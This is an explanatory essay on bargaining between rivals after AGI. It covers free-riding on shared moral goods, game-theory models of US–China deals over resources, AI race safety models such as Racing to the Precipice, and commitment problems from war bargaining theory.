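Every galaxy owner would most like the others to make consensium while she makes self-sims. Superintelligence could make contracts easy to write and enforce, but Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts would solve this problem. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, a single refusal, perhaps by someone who acts irrationally or whose wishes the organisers misjudged, would stop the project. If it requires only 90 percent of people to sign, each person may hope to be among the other 10 percent.

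Forethought models the version of the contract that requires 90 percent of people to sign. In a group of 1,000 people who value a dollar of consensium at 1 percent of a dollar of self-sims, each person has about an 89.5 percent chance of signing, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. Among 100 million people who value consensium at 0.1 percent, it succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it at only 0.001 percent, it almost never succeeds, even though each signer would get the equivalent of $900 for $1.

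Small payments to people who sign a failed contract don't help much, because free-riders are hoping the contract succeeds without them. Donation matching requires an outside source of money. Advanced technology could even make the problem worse, because someone who expected a request for money might alter her own mind so that she no longer cared about consensium. She would leave others to pay for what she used to want, and if everyone did this, nobody would pay.

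Governments already deal with free-riders by taxing them. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping one government, or a fairly small number of them, that can tax people for goods they have voted for. A single ruler would have no reason to buy consensium, while millions of independent owners couldn't make one another pay for it. The drawback of taxation is that a minority may have to fund things it doesn't value.

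Even a successful vote might not favour the values everyone shares. Forethought considers a nationalist who values a unit of self-sims at 1, a unit of benefit to her nation at 0.01 and a unit of consensium at 0.0001. If she coordinates with a billion fellow nationalists, each unit she contributes brings her 10 million units of value, compared with 1 million if she coordinates with all 10 billion people on consensium. Two rival countries could therefore both become good at funding moral public goods and still each build things the other doesn't value.

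#### Where the result fails

The argument depends on people sharing some values and differing on others. If their values converged completely, they would fund the same things without a deal, and if they shared no values, there would be no consensium to fund. Their shared values may also be worthless or harmful. For example, Forethought mentions that a group might agree to fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

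The argument also requires people to give a larger share of their income when each dollar achieves more. Someone who always gives 5 percent of her income to shared causes will do so whether her dollar brings about one dollar of spending or 10 billion, and neither coordination nor a wider distribution of wealth would change that. Forethought thinks this describes people today fairly well, since they rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the best evidence about how people behave suggests they have preferences under which the gains disappear.

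Spreading resources can reduce spending on shared goods. If each extra unit of private spending matters less than the last, a single dictator can satisfy her private wants and have plenty left over, while many people who can't coordinate spend more in total on themselves. Coordination more than makes up for this with the square-root and logarithmic curves Forethought tried, but it doesn't when people abruptly stop wanting more for themselves and care very little about the shared good. Suppose 1,000 people have 10,000 units between them, and each wants 1 unit for herself before anything else. A dictator with the same preferences would keep 1 unit and spend 9,999 on the shared good, while the 1,000 people would keep 1,000 and spend 9,000, even if they coordinated perfectly.

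Forethought also describes an acausal route, which needs no contact between the parties. A person who treats her own choice as evidence of what similar minds in unreachable civilisations will choose may fund shared goods because she expects them to do the same. Free-riding then brings no advantage, and even a world dictator might buy consensium, but only if he accepts this reasoning and thinks enough such minds exist.

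### Which moral views do well from trade

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach, on a scale where extinction counts as zero. In *Convergence and Compromise*, they ask under which kinds of moral view trade could be expected to lead to a mostly great future. They ask this about whichever view is correct, but a party in the AGI race can ask it about its own view.

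They sort views partly by whether value has a ceiling, and divide those with a ceiling by how good and bad things combine. On a joint view, the ceiling applies to the total after subtracting the bad from the good, so a huge amount of happiness can make up for a fair amount of misery. On a separate view, the ceiling applies to the good things alone, before the bad things are subtracted. Once there is enough happiness to approach the ceiling, adding more can't make up for further misery.

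Forethought concludes that trade leads to a mostly great future on every view except the linear ones, provided nobody carries out value-destroying threats, which would spoil the result on most of these views. Holders of a view with a low ceiling need only a modest share of resources, and others can provide it while giving up little. On linear views, trade probably can't make up for a small initial share, because good hybrids are so unlikely.

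This is too optimistic about views with a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, the view is linear for practical purposes, as in the argument about distant galaxies. The better outlook applies only to views that put the ceiling on humanity's own contribution, and MacAskill and Moorhouse find such views less plausible.

On separate views, a mostly great future also requires more than an absence of threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a civilisation spread across 10²² stars in which one part in 10²² is bad. If a good society around one star gets the future halfway to the ceiling, and bad things count as heavily as good ones, that one bad part keeps the future from being mostly great. People with such a view would have to persuade or pay everyone else to give up nearly every harmful practice, including those that nobody adopted as a threat.

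The verdict on linear views is too harsh when two rivals are equal. A party with a linear view and half of all resources can reach half of its maximum without trading, provided it uses them well, and any gain from trade would take it above half. With a third of the resources, it would need a fairly good hybrid to pass half, and with a hundredth, it would need a nearly perfect one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are uncertain which view is right, so they conclude that giving a small fraction of all resources to people with easily satisfied values could achieve a near-best future by many of those people's standards. If 1 percent were enough, a winner with linear values would lose only 1 percent of what it could have had. That would be a small concession in a bargain, and a winner with some goodwill could easily give it.

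### Concentrated power and majority bans

Trade can only help a moral view if somebody with resources holds it. Suppose one person in a thousand holds a particular view. If ten people chosen at random controlled the future, the chance that any of them held it would be about 1 percent. The chance would rise to 63 percent with 1,000 people and nearly 100 percent with 10,000. The people who end up controlling AGI won't be a random sample, so the real odds could be better or worse, but the number of people in control has a large effect on them.

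Power is still fairly dispersed. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* observes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Advanced AI could change this if one project ran millions of superintelligent systems. Stefan Torges of Forethought argued in November 2026 that unconstrained control of sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group a decisive strategic advantage. An agreement between two governments wouldn't stop this from happening within either one. Dividing the cosmos equally between two rulers would still leave out nearly every moral view on Earth.

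Widely held power is also dangerous, because a majority can forbid what only a minority values. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most rich countries make it a crime to distribute them, although some people value them highly and the harm to society is arguably small. In the Milky Way example, suppose the utilitarians planned to fill their galaxies with digital minds. A law against creating such minds anywhere might destroy nearly all the value the utilitarians would get from their share, with no loss to the majority.

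The utilitarians could try to buy the majority's consent, or make any division conditional on a right to use their galaxies as they like. But a right strong enough to stop the majority from interfering might also stop it from taxing them, and without taxes public goods may go unfunded.

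## Game-theory models: striking a deal before anyone has won

To a party with logarithmic values, half of everything is worth far more than an even chance of all of it. But two rivals will rarely have exactly even chances, and their chances will change as the race goes on. The appendix to Forethought's essay on early agreements extends the example of the United States and China to any odds.

### What each side would accept

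The winner again ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, winning is worth 4 to either government and losing is worth 0. If p is the chance that the United States wins, racing is worth an average of 4p to the United States and 4(1 − p) to China.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount a party would value equally. For the United States, a guarantee of r units is as good as racing when log₁₀ r = 4p, so its certainty equivalent is 10⁴ᵖ units. China's is 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. At even odds, both are 10², or 100 units. Each government would accept anything above 100, so 9,800 of the 10,000 units are surplus.

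| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

Some deal is possible unless one side is certain to win, but a clear leader would demand most of the resources. An even split gives each side 5,000 units, worth about 3.7 on the logarithmic scale. Racing is worth 4p to the United States, where p is its chance of winning, so it prefers an even split as long as p is below about 92.5 percent. The same limit applies to China, so both prefer an even split to racing when the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. Near the ends of that range, the leader would still demand more than half, because its rival would accept a tiny share rather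 than race.

### Why the surplus shrinks, and why the leader may wait

As the race proceeds, both sides learn more about who will win. If they share the same information and reason well, their best forecast of tomorrow's p is today's p, or E[pₜ₊₁] = pₜ, because they would already have adjusted their estimate for any change they expected.

The surplus is S(p) = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. It is largest at even odds and falls more and more steeply towards either end. Its second derivative, S″(p) = −16(ln 10)²(10⁴ᵖ + 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾), is always negative, so a step towards certainty loses more surplus than an equal step the other way gains. The expected surplus in the next period, E[S(pₜ₊₁)], is therefore never more than the current surplus, S(pₜ).

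Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, which makes the surplus 8,409 units. News will soon move that chance to 70 or 90 percent, with equal probability. The surplus will then be 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685.

The United States may still want to wait for the news. Suppose the two governments always split the surplus equally. The United States would get 5,789 units today, which is its minimum of 1,585 plus half the surplus. After the news it would get either 6,989 or 5,308, a gamble with a certainty equivalent of about 6,090. The leader gains from waiting because its fallback improves more after good news than it worsens after bad news. China would get 4,211 units today, but waiting is worth only about 3,759 to it.

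Forethought answers that the weaker side can offer the leader enough to settle now. China could offer the United States 6,150 units, which the United States would prefer to waiting, and China would prefer keeping the remaining 3,850 to gambling. On this reasoning, both sides should want a deal as early as possible, even if one is already well ahead.

The shrinking surplus overstates the harm of a short delay, though. In the example, it falls by 724 units on average, but if the two governments still reach a deal after the news, they will divide the same 10,000 units as before. They lose only certainty about the terms, which is worth about 150 units to them combined. The larger danger in waiting is that one side wins before they reach a deal.

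### Linear values and the danger of racing

With linear values, neither country gains from certainty. If the United States wins the race with probability p, it expects 10,000p + (1 − p) units from racing and China expects 10,000(1 − p) + p. These certainty equivalents sum to 10,001 whatever the odds, one unit more than there is to divide, so a deal creates no surplus.

A surplus can reappear if racing is dangerous. Suppose racing adds a 10 percent chance that both sides lose everything, perhaps to a misaligned AI, and that a deal would remove this danger. The certainty equivalents now sum to nine-tenths of 10,001, or about 9,001, which leaves a surplus of about 999. The surplus is the same size whatever each side's odds of winning, because a disaster would wipe out the same combined total whoever would have won. A leader with a 99 percent chance of winning would demand about 8,910 units and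 its rival about 91.

That surplus exists only if the deal makes AI development safer. If the governments divided the galaxies but kept building AI as recklessly as before, two linear parties would gain nothing. If they halved the danger to 5 percent, the surplus would be about 499.

The same danger is a problem for the logarithmic model. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a party with these values would accept any deal, however bad, to avoid the slightest chance of ending up with nothing. No government behaves like that, so the curve can't be right all the way down to zero, though it may be a fair guide to how governments compare large shares.

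### Disagreement and private information

Forethought assumes that both governments agree on the odds, but in a real race each might think it was likely to win. If two governments with logarithmic values each put their own chance at 90 percent, each would demand 3,981 units, leaving 2,038 to divide. Equally confident governments could still make a deal until each put its own chance above about 92.5 percent. If their confidence differed, a deal could fail at a lower average. A government that put its chance at 99 percent and a rival that put its own at 80 percent would together demand about 10,700 units, more than the 10,000 available. Governments with linear values have much less room for error. Without a shared danger, a deal between them fails if the chances they give themselves add up to more than 100 percent. With a 10 percent danger, that limit rises to about 111 percent.

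Each government also knows more about its own laboratories than its rival does. Suppose the United States can't tell whether China is level with it or so far behind that it has only a 10 percent chance of winning. The United States thinks the two cases are equally likely and can make one final offer. With linear values on both sides and a 10 percent danger from racing, China would need about 4,500 units to accept if it is level and about 901 if it is far behind.

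China would accept an offer slightly above 4,500 whether it is level or behind, which would leave the United States about 5,500. If China is behind, it would also accept an offer slightly above 901, which would leave the United States about 9,099. If China is level, it would refuse the lower offer, and the United States would expect about 4,500 from the race. The low offer is worth about 6,800 to the United States on average, so the United States makes it, and half the time the result is a race that both governments would have given something up to avoid. China can't prevent this by announcing that it is level, because it would say the same if it were behind.

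With logarithmic values and no added danger, the problem almost disappears. An offer slightly above 100 units would satisfy China in either case, and the United States would lose very little by making it.

### Binding people before they have reflected

These deals depend on uncertainty, so governments would have to make them before they had much time to think. Forethought distinguishes bad luck from bad judgement. Someone who insures a house that never burns down, for example, has not made a mistake. The worry is that a party will later see that it reasoned poorly even given what it knew at the time. It might sign away distant galaxies because it can't yet imagine wanting them, or stake its share on a moral view it would abandon after more reflection.

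Forethought compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. After AGI such a loss could be permanent, because people may no longer be able to earn the wealth back by working.

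One proposed safeguard is to cap what anyone can commit, for example at 10 percent of their eventual claim. Forethought suggests this mainly for individuals, but it works surprisingly well in the US–China model. If the winner hands over a tenth of its 10,000 units, it keeps 9,000 and the loser has 1,001. For a party with logarithmic values and even odds of winning, this deal is as good as a guaranteed 3,000 units or so, while racing without a deal is only as good as a guaranteed 100. The capped deal gives that party 87 percent of the maximum value, compared with 92.5 percent for an even split. So a modest deal gives such parties most of the benefit of an ambitious one and leaves most of the resources uncommitted.

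Expiry dates are less promising. A treaty could cover only the resources that will be useful within 20 years and commit both sides to negotiating again before it expires. But if one side is much stronger by then, the new terms will favor it. Because both sides will know the date in advance, they may also race for a better bargaining position, which could wreck the original deal.

Both sides could also agree in advance to cancel the deal if a future AI model, chosen by a method they both accept, finds that the deal was badly conceived. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, though rarely for poor judgement alone. But a side that has pulled ahead will have a strong incentive to argue that the terms were unwise.

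Readers of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum summary by Forethought and finm (2026), suggested more radical alternatives. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed fixing only general principles of exchange and leaving wiser successors to interpret them. OscarD would have the two countries build one superintelligence together and let it reflect on moral questions using both Western and Chinese texts. Each government presumably believes that honest reflection would vindicate its own ideology, so each might expect to benefit, and their disagreement would make a deal easier. Michael Dickens replied that countries willing to cooperate that closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe.

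### Racing to the precipice

A deal over galaxies reduces the danger of misalignment only if it leads the rivals to build AI more carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how much care rivals choose to take, and many later papers build on or respond to it.

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides who wins when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by lowering s when μ is small.

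A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how bad a rival's success is for the team. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster if the team wins, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

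es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving enmity raises s to 1 and removes the danger. With five teams and full enmity, each team chooses s = 1/5 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

The result is different if everyone knows everyone's capabilities. The strongest team wins, but the runner-up could overtake it by giving up enough safety to close the capability gap Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up would get s − Δ by overtaking and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. It is indifferent when s = Δ/e, so the leader can't be any safer than that without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. The leader can therefore take full precautions if it is far ahead, but almost none if its lead is narrow.

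The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised by the effect of information. Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own, although at low enmity it can be safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own.

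### A promised share as a way to lower enmity

A share for the loser makes a rival's victory less bad, so it lowers enmity, e. Under the capped deal, a party with logarithmic values gets a value of about 3.0 from losing with 1,001 units and about 3.95 from winning with 9,000. If a disaster is no worse than being left with 1 unit, the deal reduces that party's enmity from 1 to about 0.24. With two teams that don't know their capabilities and μ = 1, this lowers the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero. With linear values, enmity falls only to about 0.89 and the chance of disaster to 44 percent.

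The result of zero is too optimistic because it assumes teams can achieve complete safety. The contrast between the two kinds of party is more believable. A small promised share could matter a lot to rivals whose values are close to logarithmic and very little to rivals whose values are linear.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a related promise to the 2013 model. Competing firms pledge that the winner will give a fraction τ of its profits to good causes. The loser gets nothing directly, but the firms have less to fight over. The pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d measures how much firms mind the money going to those causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If firms pledge half their profits and d is 0.2, enmity falls to about 56 percent of what it was. In the main example, with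 two firms and an enmity of 0.5, even a pledge of all profits leaves firms better off if d is at most about 0.4, because they value the extra safety more than the lost profits.

In the Bova model, unlike in Forethought's, firms often have a stronger reason to sign once they know who is ahead, because a leader with only a slight lead badly needs its rivals to ease off. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe would lose by signing. Bova and colleagues infer that firms wouldn't back out of an early pledge halfway through the race, but a firm that had already won might still refuse to pay.

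A pact can also benefit the weaker side during the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse one in *The IAEA Solution*, where the trailing state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing because each side can stop cooperating if the other does. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

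### How large the share has to be

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculates how much the loser would need. Two states must decide when to deploy an AGI worth V. It is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Deployment costs I, and the loser gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

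Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares being first with being second. Being first is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large D is.

With π = 0.9, D = 1,000, I = 10 and no share for the loser, each state would rather be first once V passes about 11, but deployment has a positive expected value for the state that deploys only once V passes about 122. Between those values, both states rush to deploy even though they expect a net loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D were ten times as large, the states would still start rushing at about 11, and the region would be wider.

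Promising the loser a tenth of the value raises the point at which the rush begins only from 11 to 14. To delay deployment until the two states together expect to benefit, the share must be

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

which is about 48 percent in this example. As the catastrophe gets worse, S* approaches one half, and with an equal split nobody gains by being first. Tan assumes that both states are risk-neutral, which amounts to linear values, so this agrees with the result for enmity that a small share does little for linear parties.

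Even an equal split might not be enough if each state thinks it is the more careful one. If a state believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8, going first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1, which is worth 100 units when D is 1,000. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium, and dividing the prize differently doesn't change it. Amodei's expectation that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies avoid is a belief of this kind. To weaken this motive, rivals would have to agree on how to build AI safely as well as how to divide the prize.

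In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates the effect of the prize from that of shared danger. In the model, three AI labs choose how much computing power to put into making their systems more capable during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A lab that reaches the end of this period sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize. It also adds to a danger that all three labs face, but considers only its own share of the harm.

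| What governs the labs' speed | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab races for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab chooses alone, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit | 69 months | 6% |

In the middle case, chance decides who wins. Guaranteeing each lab a third of the prize would have the same effect, because Gan's labs care only about their average payoff. If speed matters half as much to who wins, the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. The model's equations imply the same chance of catastrophe if the labs share half the prize equally and compete for the rest.

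These numbers illustrate how the forces interact and are not a forecast. The 18 months and 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The order of the steps also matters. If each lab first has to take into account all the danger from its own research, while the contest for the prize continues, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent. Sharing the prize appears to reduce the risk so much partly because the labs are ignoring most of the danger they create.

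In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the accord won't slow them down, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much as before by going faster.

### When rivals hold back without a deal

Tan's cancellation relies on the pessimistic assumption that if one state doesn't deploy now, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system instead. If each state could expect the other to wait, waiting would reduce the danger and D would matter again.

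*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that can watch and respond to each other, choosing at every moment how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

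Danger can deter these firms because they earn profits continuously and no firm wins outright. The model fits commercial competition better than a race in which one side might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Restraint is harder with more competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that as the number of firms grows, more of a fixed pool of resources goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris's account of the paper (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The researchers also expect that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's model, if one of two evenly matched labs slows slightly, the other always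 slows as well, but with three or more labs, the rest may speed up if the prize is small compared with what each would have anyway.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a trailing state's choices also depend on how hostile it is to the leader. A moderately hostile state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, but a very hostile state that is close behind may cut corners to get ahead. If a promised share made the very hostile state less desperate, that state might act like the moderately hostile one.

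There is some evidence that people do take risks when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead, and players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. They made unsafe choices about equally often whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent.

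Fernández Domingos and Han had planned only the comparison between risk levels and a test of players' attitudes to risk, which didn't predict unsafe choices either. Their analyses of opponents' moves and race position were unplanned, so those findings are more tentative. Each player also risked only their own setback, not a disaster for both. The researchers didn't test whether guaranteeing the loser a share would make players more careful.

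### What rivals should know about each other

Governments would probably want to inspect each other's AI projects before agreeing on shares, since the terms depend on who is ahead. The 2013 model suggests this could be dangerous, but later work is more favourable to openness. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that states compete less when they discover they are far apart and more when they discover they are close. In their model, public information is less risky than private information except in very decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely.

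Fudenberg and Koh give another reason for openness. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking an understanding to go slowly. The 2013 model doesn't include this effect because its teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other.

Tan expects inspections to calm the early part of a race but destabilise the end. As long as inspections show that a rival is years from AGI, the leader has time to be careful. Once they show that the leader is about to succeed, the trailing state may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a guaranteed share for the loser, although this would prevent the rush only if the trailing state believed that the winner would hand over the share.

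## Bargaining theory: broken promises, enforcement and threats

Political scientists have studied for decades why rivals can't always rely on each other's promises, mostly to explain why wars happen.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

War destroys things that both sides want, so some division of them would usually leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such a division exists under very broad conditions, and asked why rational leaders would fail to agree on one. One reason is private information, as when a government can't tell whether its rival is level with it or far behind. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides see a deal they prefer to war, but at least one will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it.

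Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often deter cheating by refusing to cooperate next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that several kinds of war share a common cause, a large and rapid shift in power. He treats even disputes over indivisible goods as commitment problems, since the two sides could draw lots instead of fighting if the loser would accept the result. The following example uses illustrative numbers to explain his model of preventive war, which builds on Fearon's.

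Two states share 100 units of resources a year, and each would have an even chance of winning a war today. War would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources, and the winner would take the rest. One state is about to build much stronger AI, which will raise its chance of winning to 95 percent from next year on. Both states value each year's resources at 95 percent of the previous year's, so an income of 1 unit a year forever is worth 20 units today.

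If they fight now, each expects an average of 40 units a year, worth 800. If they split everything equally forever, each gets 50 a year, worth 1,000, so both prefer the split. But from next year the rising state could expect 95 percent of 80, or 76 units a year, by fighting. It won't settle for less once it is strong, so its rival can't count on more than 24 a year. Even if the rising state handed over all 100 units this year as compensation, the rival would get only 100 + (19 × 24) = 556, which is less than the 800 it expects from fighting now.

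| Outcome | Value to the rising state | Value to its rival |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 800 | 800 |
| Equal split for ever | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Most generous promise the rising state would keep | 1,444 | 556 |

The rival therefore attacks at once. This is consistent with Powell's general condition, that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is worth more than the resources saved by peace. Waiting a year would raise what the rising state can secure for itself from 800 to 1,444, a gain of 644 units, while peace saves only 400.

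The two states would stay at peace if war were more destructive or power shifted more slowly. If war destroyed 30 percent of the resources, the rival would get 700 by attacking and could get up to about 737 by waiting. If the rising state's chance of winning grew by only 5 percentage points a year, each year's shift would be worth at most 36 units, and Powell's condition for breakdown wouldn't hold at any point as that chance rose from 50 to 95 percent.

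The rival in this example fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even though it knows exactly how strong the other side is and doesn't expect to be attacked. Fearon thinks similar fears of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914. In an AI race, the first attack might target computers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the argument that great powers will use cyberattacks or even missiles against a rival's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence alone. A leader in the race that could make a believable promise to share would therefore protect itself as well as its rival.

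Some concessions, such as chips, power plants and strategic territory, also shift power because they make their new owner stronger. Powell finds that small concessions like these needn't cause a war, but one large jump in power can. If war destroys a fifth of the resources and both sides are patient, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points to cause a war.

### Promises made by whoever holds power

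The economist Daron Acemoglu described the same difficulty inside a country in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever owns what at the start. A political version would predict that even a dictator chooses policies that make the country rich, then takes a payment from everyone who gains. Acemoglu objects that nobody can enforce contracts against the state, because the state is the enforcer. Citizens can't rely on a ruler's promise not to seize their new wealth, and a ruler who steps down can't rely on the citizens' promise to keep paying him.

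This weakens Forethought's argument that a trailing government can always offer the leader enough to settle now. The argument relies on the Coase theorem, which assumes that both sides will honour their contract. The winner of an AGI race would have much the same freedom to break it as Acemoglu's ruler.

A laboratory study, *The Political Coase Theorem*, found that people reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when their powers of commitment were unequal or committing required them to redistribute political power. This is encouraging for partial remedies, although an experiment can't reproduce the temptation to break a promise when the gain is control of the world.

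Governments also contain factions. In another of Powell's models, two countries would both gain from a settlement, but the faction governing one of them is more likely to stay in office if it fights and wins. That faction may prefer a large share of what survives a war to a smaller share of everything there would be without one. A leader could break a power-sharing deal for the same reason, even if keeping it would be better for most people in the country.

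### Why a decisive advantage is the extreme case

If the rising state had a decisive strategic advantage, its chance of winning would approach 100 percent, and it might win with very few losses. In the limit, the rival in the numerical example could count on nothing after the first year. Countries can normally punish a broken treaty by cutting off trade or military cooperation, but they couldn't meaningfully constrain a state with this kind of lead. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50 percent chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

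Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might reassure other countries that it would never use such an advantage to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles. First, American behaviour today is weak evidence of what the country would do with far more power, and a fine that looks enormous now might be trivial in an economy transformed by AI. Second, American intentions could change, because new people take office and power can change the people who hold it.

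Leaders often make a promise believable by publicly staking their reputation on it. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Governments hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which a decisive advantage could end. An aggressive government could also make the same promises as a restrained one and wait until it no longer had to keep them. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it later wanted to.

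The problem is easier if other countries are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, or whether the United States would abuse it. Patell and Guest think a modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent an attack. But a promise that prevents an attack may still leave the loser with little, because other countries may be content to know that they will survive, even if they get much less than half the galaxies.

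How strong enforcement must be depends on what the winner values. Suppose the United States has won all 10,000 units in Forethought's model and must decide whether to give China half, as agreed. If it refuses, retaliation might leave it with 1 unit. With logarithmic values, a 7.5 percent chance of that outcome is enough to make it keep the deal. With linear values, the chance has to be about 50 percent. If the deal gives away only a tenth of the resources, the figures fall to about 1 percent and 10 percent. So fairly unreliable enforcement could hold a government with logarithmic values to a modest deal, as long as the winner still faced some risk of retaliation.

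### Five ways to make a deal hold

Forethought discusses several ways to keep the winner exposed to some penalty, or to stop either side from winning outright.

#### Balanced growth

Two powers could agree to grow in proportion, so that neither gets far enough ahead to dominate. If one grew too fast or took extra resources, the other would retaliate. Suppose each gets 50 units a year by keeping to the deal. A power that cheats gets 80 for one year, after which retaliation leaves both with 40. Cheating gains it 30 units once and loses it 10 in every later year, so cheating isn't worthwhile for a power that values next year's resources at three-quarters or more of this year's. But if cheating could bring all 100 units every year from then on, a power would gain by cheating however patient it was.

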